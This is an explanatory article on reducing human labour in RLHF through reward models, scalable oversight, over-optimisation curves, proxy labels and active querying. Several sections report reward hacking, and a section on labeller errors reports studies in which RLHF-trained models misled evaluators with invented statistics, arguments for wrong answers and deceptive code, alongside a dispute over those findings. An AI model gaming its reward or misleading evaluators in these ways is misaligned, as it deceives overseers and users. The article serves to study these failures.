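# Reducing human labour in language model training with sparse feedback, proxy reward models and behavioural audits

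## Where human labour enters standard RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which output a person would prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the second model. Developers use RLHF after pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Nobody can write the goal of following instructions as a formula, and Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats recorded preferences as a proxy for the score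 such a formula would give.

Training on mathematics problems or code needs no human judge when a program can check the answer or run tests. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call tasks that a program cannot check "fuzzy" and give alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy as examples. On these tasks, a person has to judge which outputs are good.

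### From demonstrations to a reward model

The usual pattern for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3. Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) still presents InstructGPT's three steps as canonical.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This gives the later stages a starting model that already follows instructions passably.

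Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 preference labels (records that one output is better than another) and nine yield 36. The extra labels take little additional work, but they overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the model trained on them overfitted after a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together.

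That model is the reward model. It is a copy of a language model with the last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the score r. The link between scores and human choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

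Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the contractor's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

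Any two of these contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which is also roughly the probability the formula gives for a gap of one point. The formula assumes that a single scale underlies people's choices. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a response that is helpful but slightly untrue still gets only one number. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming that one answer in ten was random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%, however large the gap in scores.

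### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The last step uses no human labour. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes responses that scored better than expected more likely. InstructGPT went through 256,000 such episodes, on about 31,000 prompts for which no contractor had written or ranked responses.

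The policy does not train on the raw score alone. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 100 times as likely to write a response, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is about 4.6, so the response loses 0.23 points with the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, or 0.09 with InstructGPT's β of 0.02. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

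Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps it close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. The second effect matters for labour because a fixed stock of human comparisons covers only a certain range of outputs, and the penalty keeps the policy roughly inside that range. When the penalty was too weak, the researchers saw over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while people like the outputs less.

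### The reward model as a labour-saving device

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error over many attempts. Christiano and colleagues decided that having a person reward each attempt would be "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead trained a reward model on human comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

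With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and the results were less consistent; in Qbert the system never learned to beat the first level from human judgements. A hopping robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons gathered in under an hour. People judged less than 1% of the systems' interactions, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method reduced the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. They expected diminishing returns from reducing it further, because the computing already cost about as much as the labour.

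Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and their 64,832 comparisons took contractors thousands of hours. Before comparing two summaries, a contractor wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, because this exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post would miss. The comparisons covered at most about 130,000 summaries, and the reward model then scored a million in a reinforcement learning run.

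In InstructGPT, reusing the reward model across training runs reduced human labour. Contractors ranked four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts, so they read somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 responses. That is about as many as the reward model scored in one run of 256,000 episodes. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of several sizes against the same reward model, and each further run needed no new training labels.

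Adding more labels improves a reward model slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.1%, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 added little more than 3%. Meanwhile, training runs have come to produce far more outputs. Lambert's lecture cites a 2026 model, Beam, whose reinforcement learning phase ran for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. Reviewing each attempt for one minute would take a person about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 working years.

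### Where people still work

Comparing outputs remains the most familiar job, and it involves a constant trade-off between quality and quantity. On comparisons that several contractors had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single contractor agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. They still collected mostly one judgement per pair, because three judgements on one pair cost as much as one judgement on each of three pairs. Ouyang and colleagues made the same choice. Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself, as the researchers on Stiennon's summarisation project agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Developers have begun to automate this work, and Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, says AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation.

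Expert grading is harder to delegate. Ye and Benton consider tasks that only a small group of people can judge well, or that take a very long time to evaluate properly. One of their test tasks is writing a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in an AI alignment project. In their study, a stronger language model was used in place of the expert, and training directly on its scores took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. A human specialist who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 17,000 hours.

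People also write the labelling criteria, which takes far fewer hours than labelling but affects every label. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They also asked contractors to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty. The finished model sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that contractors had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

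The remaining job is to check the trained model, which includes finding such faults. Contractors rated InstructGPT's responses on a scale from one to seven and marked specific problems such as invented facts or harmful advice. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. Contractors who had produced no training labels preferred the model about as often as those who had, which is some evidence that it had not merely fitted the tastes of a few people. The reward model is a poor substitute for this check because, if it gives high scores to needless hedging, its scores will not show that the policy hedges too much.

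### Two senses of scalable oversight

AI safety researchers discuss the shortage of human judgement under the name scalable oversight, and they use the name for two different problems.

People sometimes cannot judge a model's output. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. Proposed remedies include debate, where a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge. Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, in which people without specialist knowledge questioned an unreliable AI assistant and then answered difficult exam and reading questions. These participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone. In the full version of this experimental design, experts come in only at the end,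 to check whether the non-experts succeeded.

The other problem is that people can judge any single output but cannot judge enough of them. The term's original meaning was closer to this one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want to know how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. So the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which it can easily satisfy without doing what the user wants. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, likewise lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation first among the practical challenges behind the term.

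Amodei and colleagues formulate this as a training problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The system receives its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The episodes with rewards may be a random sample, or the system may request the ones that would teach it most. Learning from these alone would be very slow, so the aim is to use the other episodes too and learn almost as fast as if every episode had a reward. As a first experiment, they suggest showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

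"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats much of the problem as finding proxies and learning when to trust them. A cleaning robot might discover that a quick "is the room clean?" predicts the user's detailed verdict, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts the quick answer. If the robot sweeps a mess under the rug, the check is no longer reliable, but an occasional thorough inspection would expose this. The paper also lists the approach used by the reward model in RLHF, which is to train a model to predict the reward and use its estimates for unlabelled episodes. It adds that these estimates should be given some weighting to reflect lower confidence. The standard RLHF pipeline omits this weighting and treats a predicted score exactly as it would treat a person's.

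In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that this second problem is the more central one in practice. Shlegeris describes AI systems that take a great many actions, any one of which a person could understand with enough investigation. A discussion below the essay gives the example of an AI system that submits a change to a software project. A reviewer can read the code, the tests and the record of how the system worked, and judge whether the change is good or introduces a vulnerability, but it is hard to do this for every change. Shlegeris therefore measures an oversight method by the quality of judgement it gives for a certain amount of human time. With 1,000 hours available, a team can review 1,000 outputs for an hour each or 60,000 outputs for a minute each, but the one-minute reviews will miss anything that takes longer than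 a minute to notice.

How many labels to buy, and how much to spend on each, depends on how much a model learns from each one. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best with far fewer and far more expensive labels than they buy today. He also distinguishes having too few labels from getting them too late, since a judgement on last month's outputs is less useful for a model that has changed since then. He concedes that the two senses of scalable oversight can't be separated for actions so subtle that judging them would use up a project's whole budget.

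The methods in the following sections address the second problem. They assume that somebody can judge an output well given enough time, and they try to use that time where it helps most. People, including experts where the task needs them, judge a small number of outputs and write down their criteria. Developers train a proxy reward model on those judgements, sometimes with extra labels from AI judges, and use it to score the far larger number of outputs that training produces. They watch for over-optimisation and refit the proxy at intervals, perhaps weekly, on fresh human judgements. After training, they run a behavioural audit, a search for unwanted behaviour that does not rely on the reward used in training. People then decide whether each finding is a fault, revise the criteria if necessary and supply the labels for the next version of the proxy.

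## When a reward model can stand in for human judgement

A proxy reward model can usefully replace human judgement only if training against it also raises the ground-truth reward, which is the score a careful human or an expert would give. Having people check every output would use up the labour saved, so developers rely on indirect evidence about the proxy.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

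The usual evidence that a reward model can stand in for human judgement is its accuracy on a test set of human comparisons held out from training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), one such benchmark, found that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF results. Its scores predicted how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Reinforcement learning results also depended on details of the training run that a general benchmark cannot capture.

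A reward model that matches human judgement on a fixed test set may still fail during training, partly because the test set contains outputs from particular models, while training keeps changing what the policy writes. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe the same weakness in the simulators that engineers use to train control systems. A simulator may be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial point, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

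*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy's score gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature. Suppose the third answer has this feature in full and the other two lack it. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy for the proxy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

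| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Proxy score | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | |
| Probability before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Probability with β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Probability with β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

The proxy correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting model, because the third answer rarely turns up. Moderate training improves the policy, but with a weaker penalty, the policy mostly gives the worst of the three answers.

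The same thing happens with real reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of over-optimisation to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data, because the data come from the starting model and the policy moves away from it.

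### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be trained against a proxy reward model before the ground-truth reward falls. Human labels would have cost too much for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, whose score they called the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

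The curves depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. With constants a and b for each proxy, the gold reward R follows:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the first formula becomes R = d(1 − 0.1d). Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero at d = 5, so the gold reward peaks at 2.5, at a KL divergence of 25. At d = 10 the policy is no better than before training. The curve is flat near the peak, so a developer who stops somewhat early loses little. Stopping at d = 4 gives 2.4, as does overshooting to d = 6. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small error in estimating a or b can move the estimated peak a long way.

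Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not produce this fall. If the proxy's score were the gold reward plus such noise, with the same variance as the gold reward, each extra proxy point would still bring half a point of gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or something other than noise causes the fall, such as a flaw that the policy learns to exploit.

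Some of their results bear directly on how many labels to buy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold reward, but going over the same data four times did not. Larger proxies also gave better results. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

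*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves in methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Omitting the reward model therefore does not avoid over-optimisation. Correcting for response length did not help either, and may have made over-optimisation worse.

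Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality between responses, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p measures how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If K is far below the logarithm, the developer could get more improvement by allowing a larger K. If it is far above, the policy may over-optimise against a proxy that the data cannot support.

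To test this, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. Each proxy's highest gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. Log M fitted almost as well in several of the tests, but growth in proportion to M or √M did not fit. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses, with no human labels and no policy training. The theory also assumes that developers pick pairs for comparison without using anything they have learned about the responses' quality, so a method that uses this information might do better.

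The KL divergence at which performance begins to fall varies a great deal from task to task. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning problems against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, although the figure for a whole response would be larger if the software averaged it over single words or word fragments. By the end of training, the model got 141 of 320 test problems wrong that it had previously got right, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

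### When training against a proxy raises the ground-truth reward

A developer would like to know before training whether a proxy will help. Ye and Benton derive a condition from a single small training step. The policy's average ground-truth reward is J, the average of R_true(x, y) over prompts x and the policy's outputs y. An output's advantage is how much better it scores than the average output for the same prompt. Ye and Benton approximate the step as changing each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy:

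Δπ(y|x) ≈ η · π(y|x) · A_proxy(x, y)

where η is the size of the step. The change in J is the sum of these changes in probability, each multiplied by the ground-truth reward of the output. This gives

ΔJ ≈ η · E[ R_true(x, y) · A_proxy(x, y) ]

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's outputs. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the average product of ground-truth reward and proxy advantage. Suppose that a policy gives two outputs equally often and an expert scores them 8 and 4. If the proxy scores them 7 and 5, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the average product is (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If the proxy scores them 5 and 7, the average product is −2 and training makes the policy worse.

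For each prompt, the proxy advantages average to zero, so subtracting the expert's average score from R_true doesn't change the average product. That product is then the covariance between the expert's advantages and the proxy's, which has the same sign as their correlation. In this argument, ΔJ can therefore be positive only if the correlation is positive. When the correlation is zero, the proxy's advantages have no linear relation to the expert's, and the gains and losses from the step cancel.

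*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves an exact version for a simpler kind of training, in which a model imitates only its own successful attempts. The gain from using a proxy definition of success, divided by the gain from using the true one, equals the correlation between the two sets of advantages multiplied by how strongly the chance of success varies between actions under the proxy, relative to the true definition. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 can therefore match the gain from the true definition if the chance of success varies twice as strongly under the proxy.

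Ye and Benton found that, in practice, a positive correlation did not guarantee a gain in the expert's reward. In later rounds of one training run, the correlation was sometimes positive while that reward was falling. This can happen in several ways without contradicting the derivation.

Most importantly, it covers only one small step, after which the policy writes different outputs and the correlation changes. In the example with three answers, the correlation between proxy score and true quality is 0.82 before training. It is close to −1 once the policy gives almost nothing but the first and third answers, because the proxy ranks those two in the wrong order. Ye and Benton also saw correlations decline during training, and the decline tended to be faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise.

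The approximation also treats each output separately. A real training step changes weights that all outputs share, so making one good story more likely may also make the policy's other stories longer or more repetitive.

Averaging the correlation over prompts can also be misleading. Suppose the proxy's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on each of two prompts. On the first, the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and their correlation with the proxy's is 0.5. On the second, the expert's standard deviation is 4 points and the correlation is −0.2. The average correlation is +0.15, but the average covariance is −0.15, so training would lower the expert's reward overall.

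Measuring the correlation cleanly took roughly 1,000 expert-graded outputs. Ye and Benton recommend using the correlation mainly to choose between proxies built in similar ways, where a higher correlation usually went with better results after training. A high correlation is much weaker evidence that any particular proxy is safe to train against.

### When cheap labels reduce the need for expert labels

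A proxy may also come from people who are less skilled than the expert but easier to find. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) work out conditions under which plentiful proxy labels provably reduce the number of expert labels a model needs. In their example, developers have a few judgements from an experienced doctor and many from student doctors. If developers simply pool the two, the students' judgements dominate and the model's policy ends up close to the students'. No amount of student data alone will teach the model the experienced doctor's policy where it differs from the students'.

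Zhu and colleagues instead train in two stages. The model first learns from the students' preferences. The developers then freeze what it has learned and use the experienced doctor's preferences to train only a small adapter, which converts the advice a student would give into the advice the doctor would give. The method works under four conditions:

- The student and the expert group prompts in the same way. If the expert would answer two prompts alike, so would the student, and the reverse.
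- The student's range covers the expert's. Any pattern of advice that the expert gives to some patient is one that the student gives to some patient, perhaps the wrong one.
- A small number of dimensions, D, is enough to describe all these patterns of advice.
- Where the student's advice for two prompts differs slightly, the expert's does not differ enormously. Zhu and colleagues write this as distance(expert's advice on x₁ and x₂) ≤ L · distance(student's advice on x₁ and x₂), for some fixed number L.

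The student doctor in the example meets these conditions despite being wrong. Two young patients report headaches in the morning. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a test because a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour. Each doctor treats these two patients alike and treats a third patient, who has a fever and back pain, differently. The adapter can therefore learn to order the test wherever the student would prescribe painkillers for morning headaches.

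The adapter could not do so if the student gave the same advice for morning headaches as for headaches at any other time of day, because the adapter would then receive the same input in both cases and return the same answer. The method can correct a consistent mistake but not restore a distinction that the cheaper labeller never made.

Crowd workers with no medical training, by contrast, are likely to miss details that matter to a doctor, and many kinds of medical advice would never occur to them. Zhu and colleagues say that developers should not expect the conditions to hold for crowdsourced preferences, or when some labellers may be hostile.

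When the conditions hold, the theoretical saving is very large. The bound on the number of expert labels contains a factor (c/ε)^D, where ε is the acceptable error and c is a constant. Without the students' data, the exponent is instead the much higher dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompts. If c/ε were 10, raising the exponent from 3 to 10 would raise the factor from 1,000 to 10 billion. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller, and the proof assumes that the first stage has learned its part perfectly. Developers would also need some expert time to check that the students and the expert group prompts alike.

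The conditions are more useful as a guide to hiring labellers. They favour people who notice what an expert notices, even if those people often draw the wrong conclusion.

### Errors that the proxy inherits from its labellers

A reward model that predicts its labellers perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. Held-out accuracy will not reveal this, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

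Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes more frequent, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the reading task, they trained one policy on a reward model fitted to people's evaluations of such arguments, and another on a general reward model fitted to preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare responses from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed its two easiest tests.

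They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming skills to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and students had ten. Participants were paid more for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
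| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the change in correctness with the general reward model at −1.8 points. After training on the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness as a check, correctness improved and the models' wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

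These results are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to exploiting the reward. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that, in theory, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say that this has happened in practice. The other experiments remain unsettled, but the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

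*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides similar evidence. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured in a test about marketplaces. In a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims rose less, as did paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

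Labels can also be unreliable before training begins. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is presented. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Such a problem would be hard to spot from published reports. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figures for agreement between annotators in their methodology sections.

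When labellers share an error, collecting more labels from them under the same time limits will not fix it, but a few slower, more careful judgements can at least reveal it. This is one reason to keep some expert labels out of the proxy's training data and use them only for checking.

### Ensembles, information bottlenecks and early stopping

Developers have several ways to keep a proxy reward model reliable for longer during training. Most of them address the proxy's errors on outputs unlike its training data, rather than mistakes made by the people who labelled that data.

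An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. If three of them score a response at 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, their average is 1.1, but a cautious developer can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. The policy then gains little from outputs that only some of the models score highly. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, credit earlier work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues with showing that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues add in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". One would expect this if the models learn from the same labels. If the labellers favoured apologies, all the models may score apologies highly, and no disagreement will appear. Disagreement within an ensemble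 can also help developers choose which outputs to send to people.

Miao and colleagues propose InfoRM, a single reward model that compresses each response into a short internal summary before scoring it. Training favours summaries that predict people's preferences and penalises any other information they keep about the response. This is meant to discard features such as length when they do not help predict preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on InfoRM consistently had higher win rates than policies trained on a standard reward model. But if labellers prefer longer answers, length helps predict their preferences, so training favours keeping it in the summary.

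The summaries also provide a warning signal. Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that responses exploiting the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses in the space of summaries. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. A response counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the starting model's responses. A rising share of outliers during training suggests that developers should stop or change the settings. Developers can also subtract a distance penalty from the reward, which further improved results and restricts the policy less than a KL penalty does. The signal needs no new human labels. However, GPT-4 was used to label which responses exploited the reward, so the results mainly show that the method detects exploitation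 GPT-4 can recognise. The method may also miss a fault that was already common in the starting model, such as needless hedging.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a way to get more use from comparisons people have already made. After some training (200,000 samples in one illustration), developers retrain the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. Repeating this led to a higher final reward without any new data, while standard training stagnated. Reweighting cannot help with kinds of output that are missing from the old comparisons.

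The simplest remedy is to stop training before the ground-truth reward falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect. It made training settle earlier but did not raise the ground-truth reward at any given KL divergence. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping needs some measure of the ground truth, which requires labels. In experiments that corrected the proxy through its prompt, Ye and Benton collected 100 fresh expert judgements every 50 training steps. They stopped training when the expert's reward had dropped by more than one standard deviation since the previous check. They could not work out the stopping point in advance, because runs with identical data but different random seeds began to over-optimise at different times. These checks and the choice between proxies used most of their expert label budget.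 At ten minutes per output, a single check would take a human specialist nearly 17 hours.

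## Choosing which outputs people judge

The benefit of extra preference labels slowly diminishes when developers choose pairs of outputs without considering what the reward model already predicts well. Many of those pairs have an obvious winner or differ only in wording, so labelling them improves the reward model very little. In active querying, developers send people the outputs whose judgements they expect to improve the reward model most.

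Choosing which outputs people judge is an idea much older than language models, and earlier attempts to apply it to these models reportedly needed two to five times fewer labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report needing more than ten times fewer labels on a wider range of prompts. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other tasks.

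### From sixteen responses to one question

The algorithm works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt. It picks each word or word fragment at random from its five likeliest options, which keeps the responses varied.
2. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, 100 extra parts of the reward model, called heads, each predict the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other.
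3. The algorithm calculates the variance of the 100 predictions for each pair and sends the judge the pair with the highest variance.
4. When the 64 judgements come back, the reward model and then the policy update. The updated policy writes the responses for the next batch.

A standard reward model has one head, a small network that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. Here a main head supplies the score for training the policy, and the 100 extra heads are used to estimate how uncertain that score is. Each extra head adds the outputs of two small networks to the main score. Both networks start with random weights, but one is trained on the judge's choices while the other stays fixed. Where there is plenty of relevant data, the trained network can learn to cancel out the fixed network's arbitrary output, so the extra heads give similar scores. Elsewhere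 the arbitrary outputs remain and the scores differ.

A reward model of this kind is an epistemic neural network. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. The extra heads add well under 5% to the parameter count.

Suppose there were only five heads, and they gave these probabilities that a person prefers response A to response B:

| Pair | Predictions of the five heads | Mean | Variance |
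|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed toss-up | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Agreed winner | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

A reward model that gave only the mean would give the same output for the toss-up and the disputed pair. In the toss-up, every head predicts an even split, so either answer gives all the heads the same loss. In the disputed pair, a vote for A gives a loss of 2.30 to the head that predicted 0.1 but only 0.11 to the head that predicted 0.9. One answer about the disputed pair gives 0.32 bits of information about which head is right, while one answer about either of the other pairs gives none, so only the disputed pair is worth a person's time.

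In one of the real prompts, a user asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the two positive answers would show little more than which wording a person prefers.

The algorithm still collects one label for every prompt, even when the heads mostly agree on every pair. Asghari and colleagues suggest that future work also select the prompts. Selection also replaces labour with computing. To collect 20,000 labels, the policy generates at least 320,000 responses, of which the judge reads 40,000.

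### Updating the models after every batch

The main head trains on the new choices with the usual loss for preference labels. The policy then trains on the judged pair, and also on the responses that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest among the sixteen. It repeats this step on another 64 prompts, choosing pairs by the reward model's scores alone. If the reward model gives a probability p that a person prefers a response to its rival, the training signal for that response is:

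signal = p − ½ + ε

Here ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If p is 0.7 for one response, and therefore 0.3 for its rival, and ε is 0.01, the signals are +0.21 and −0.19. Training therefore pushes slightly harder towards the better response than away from the worse one.

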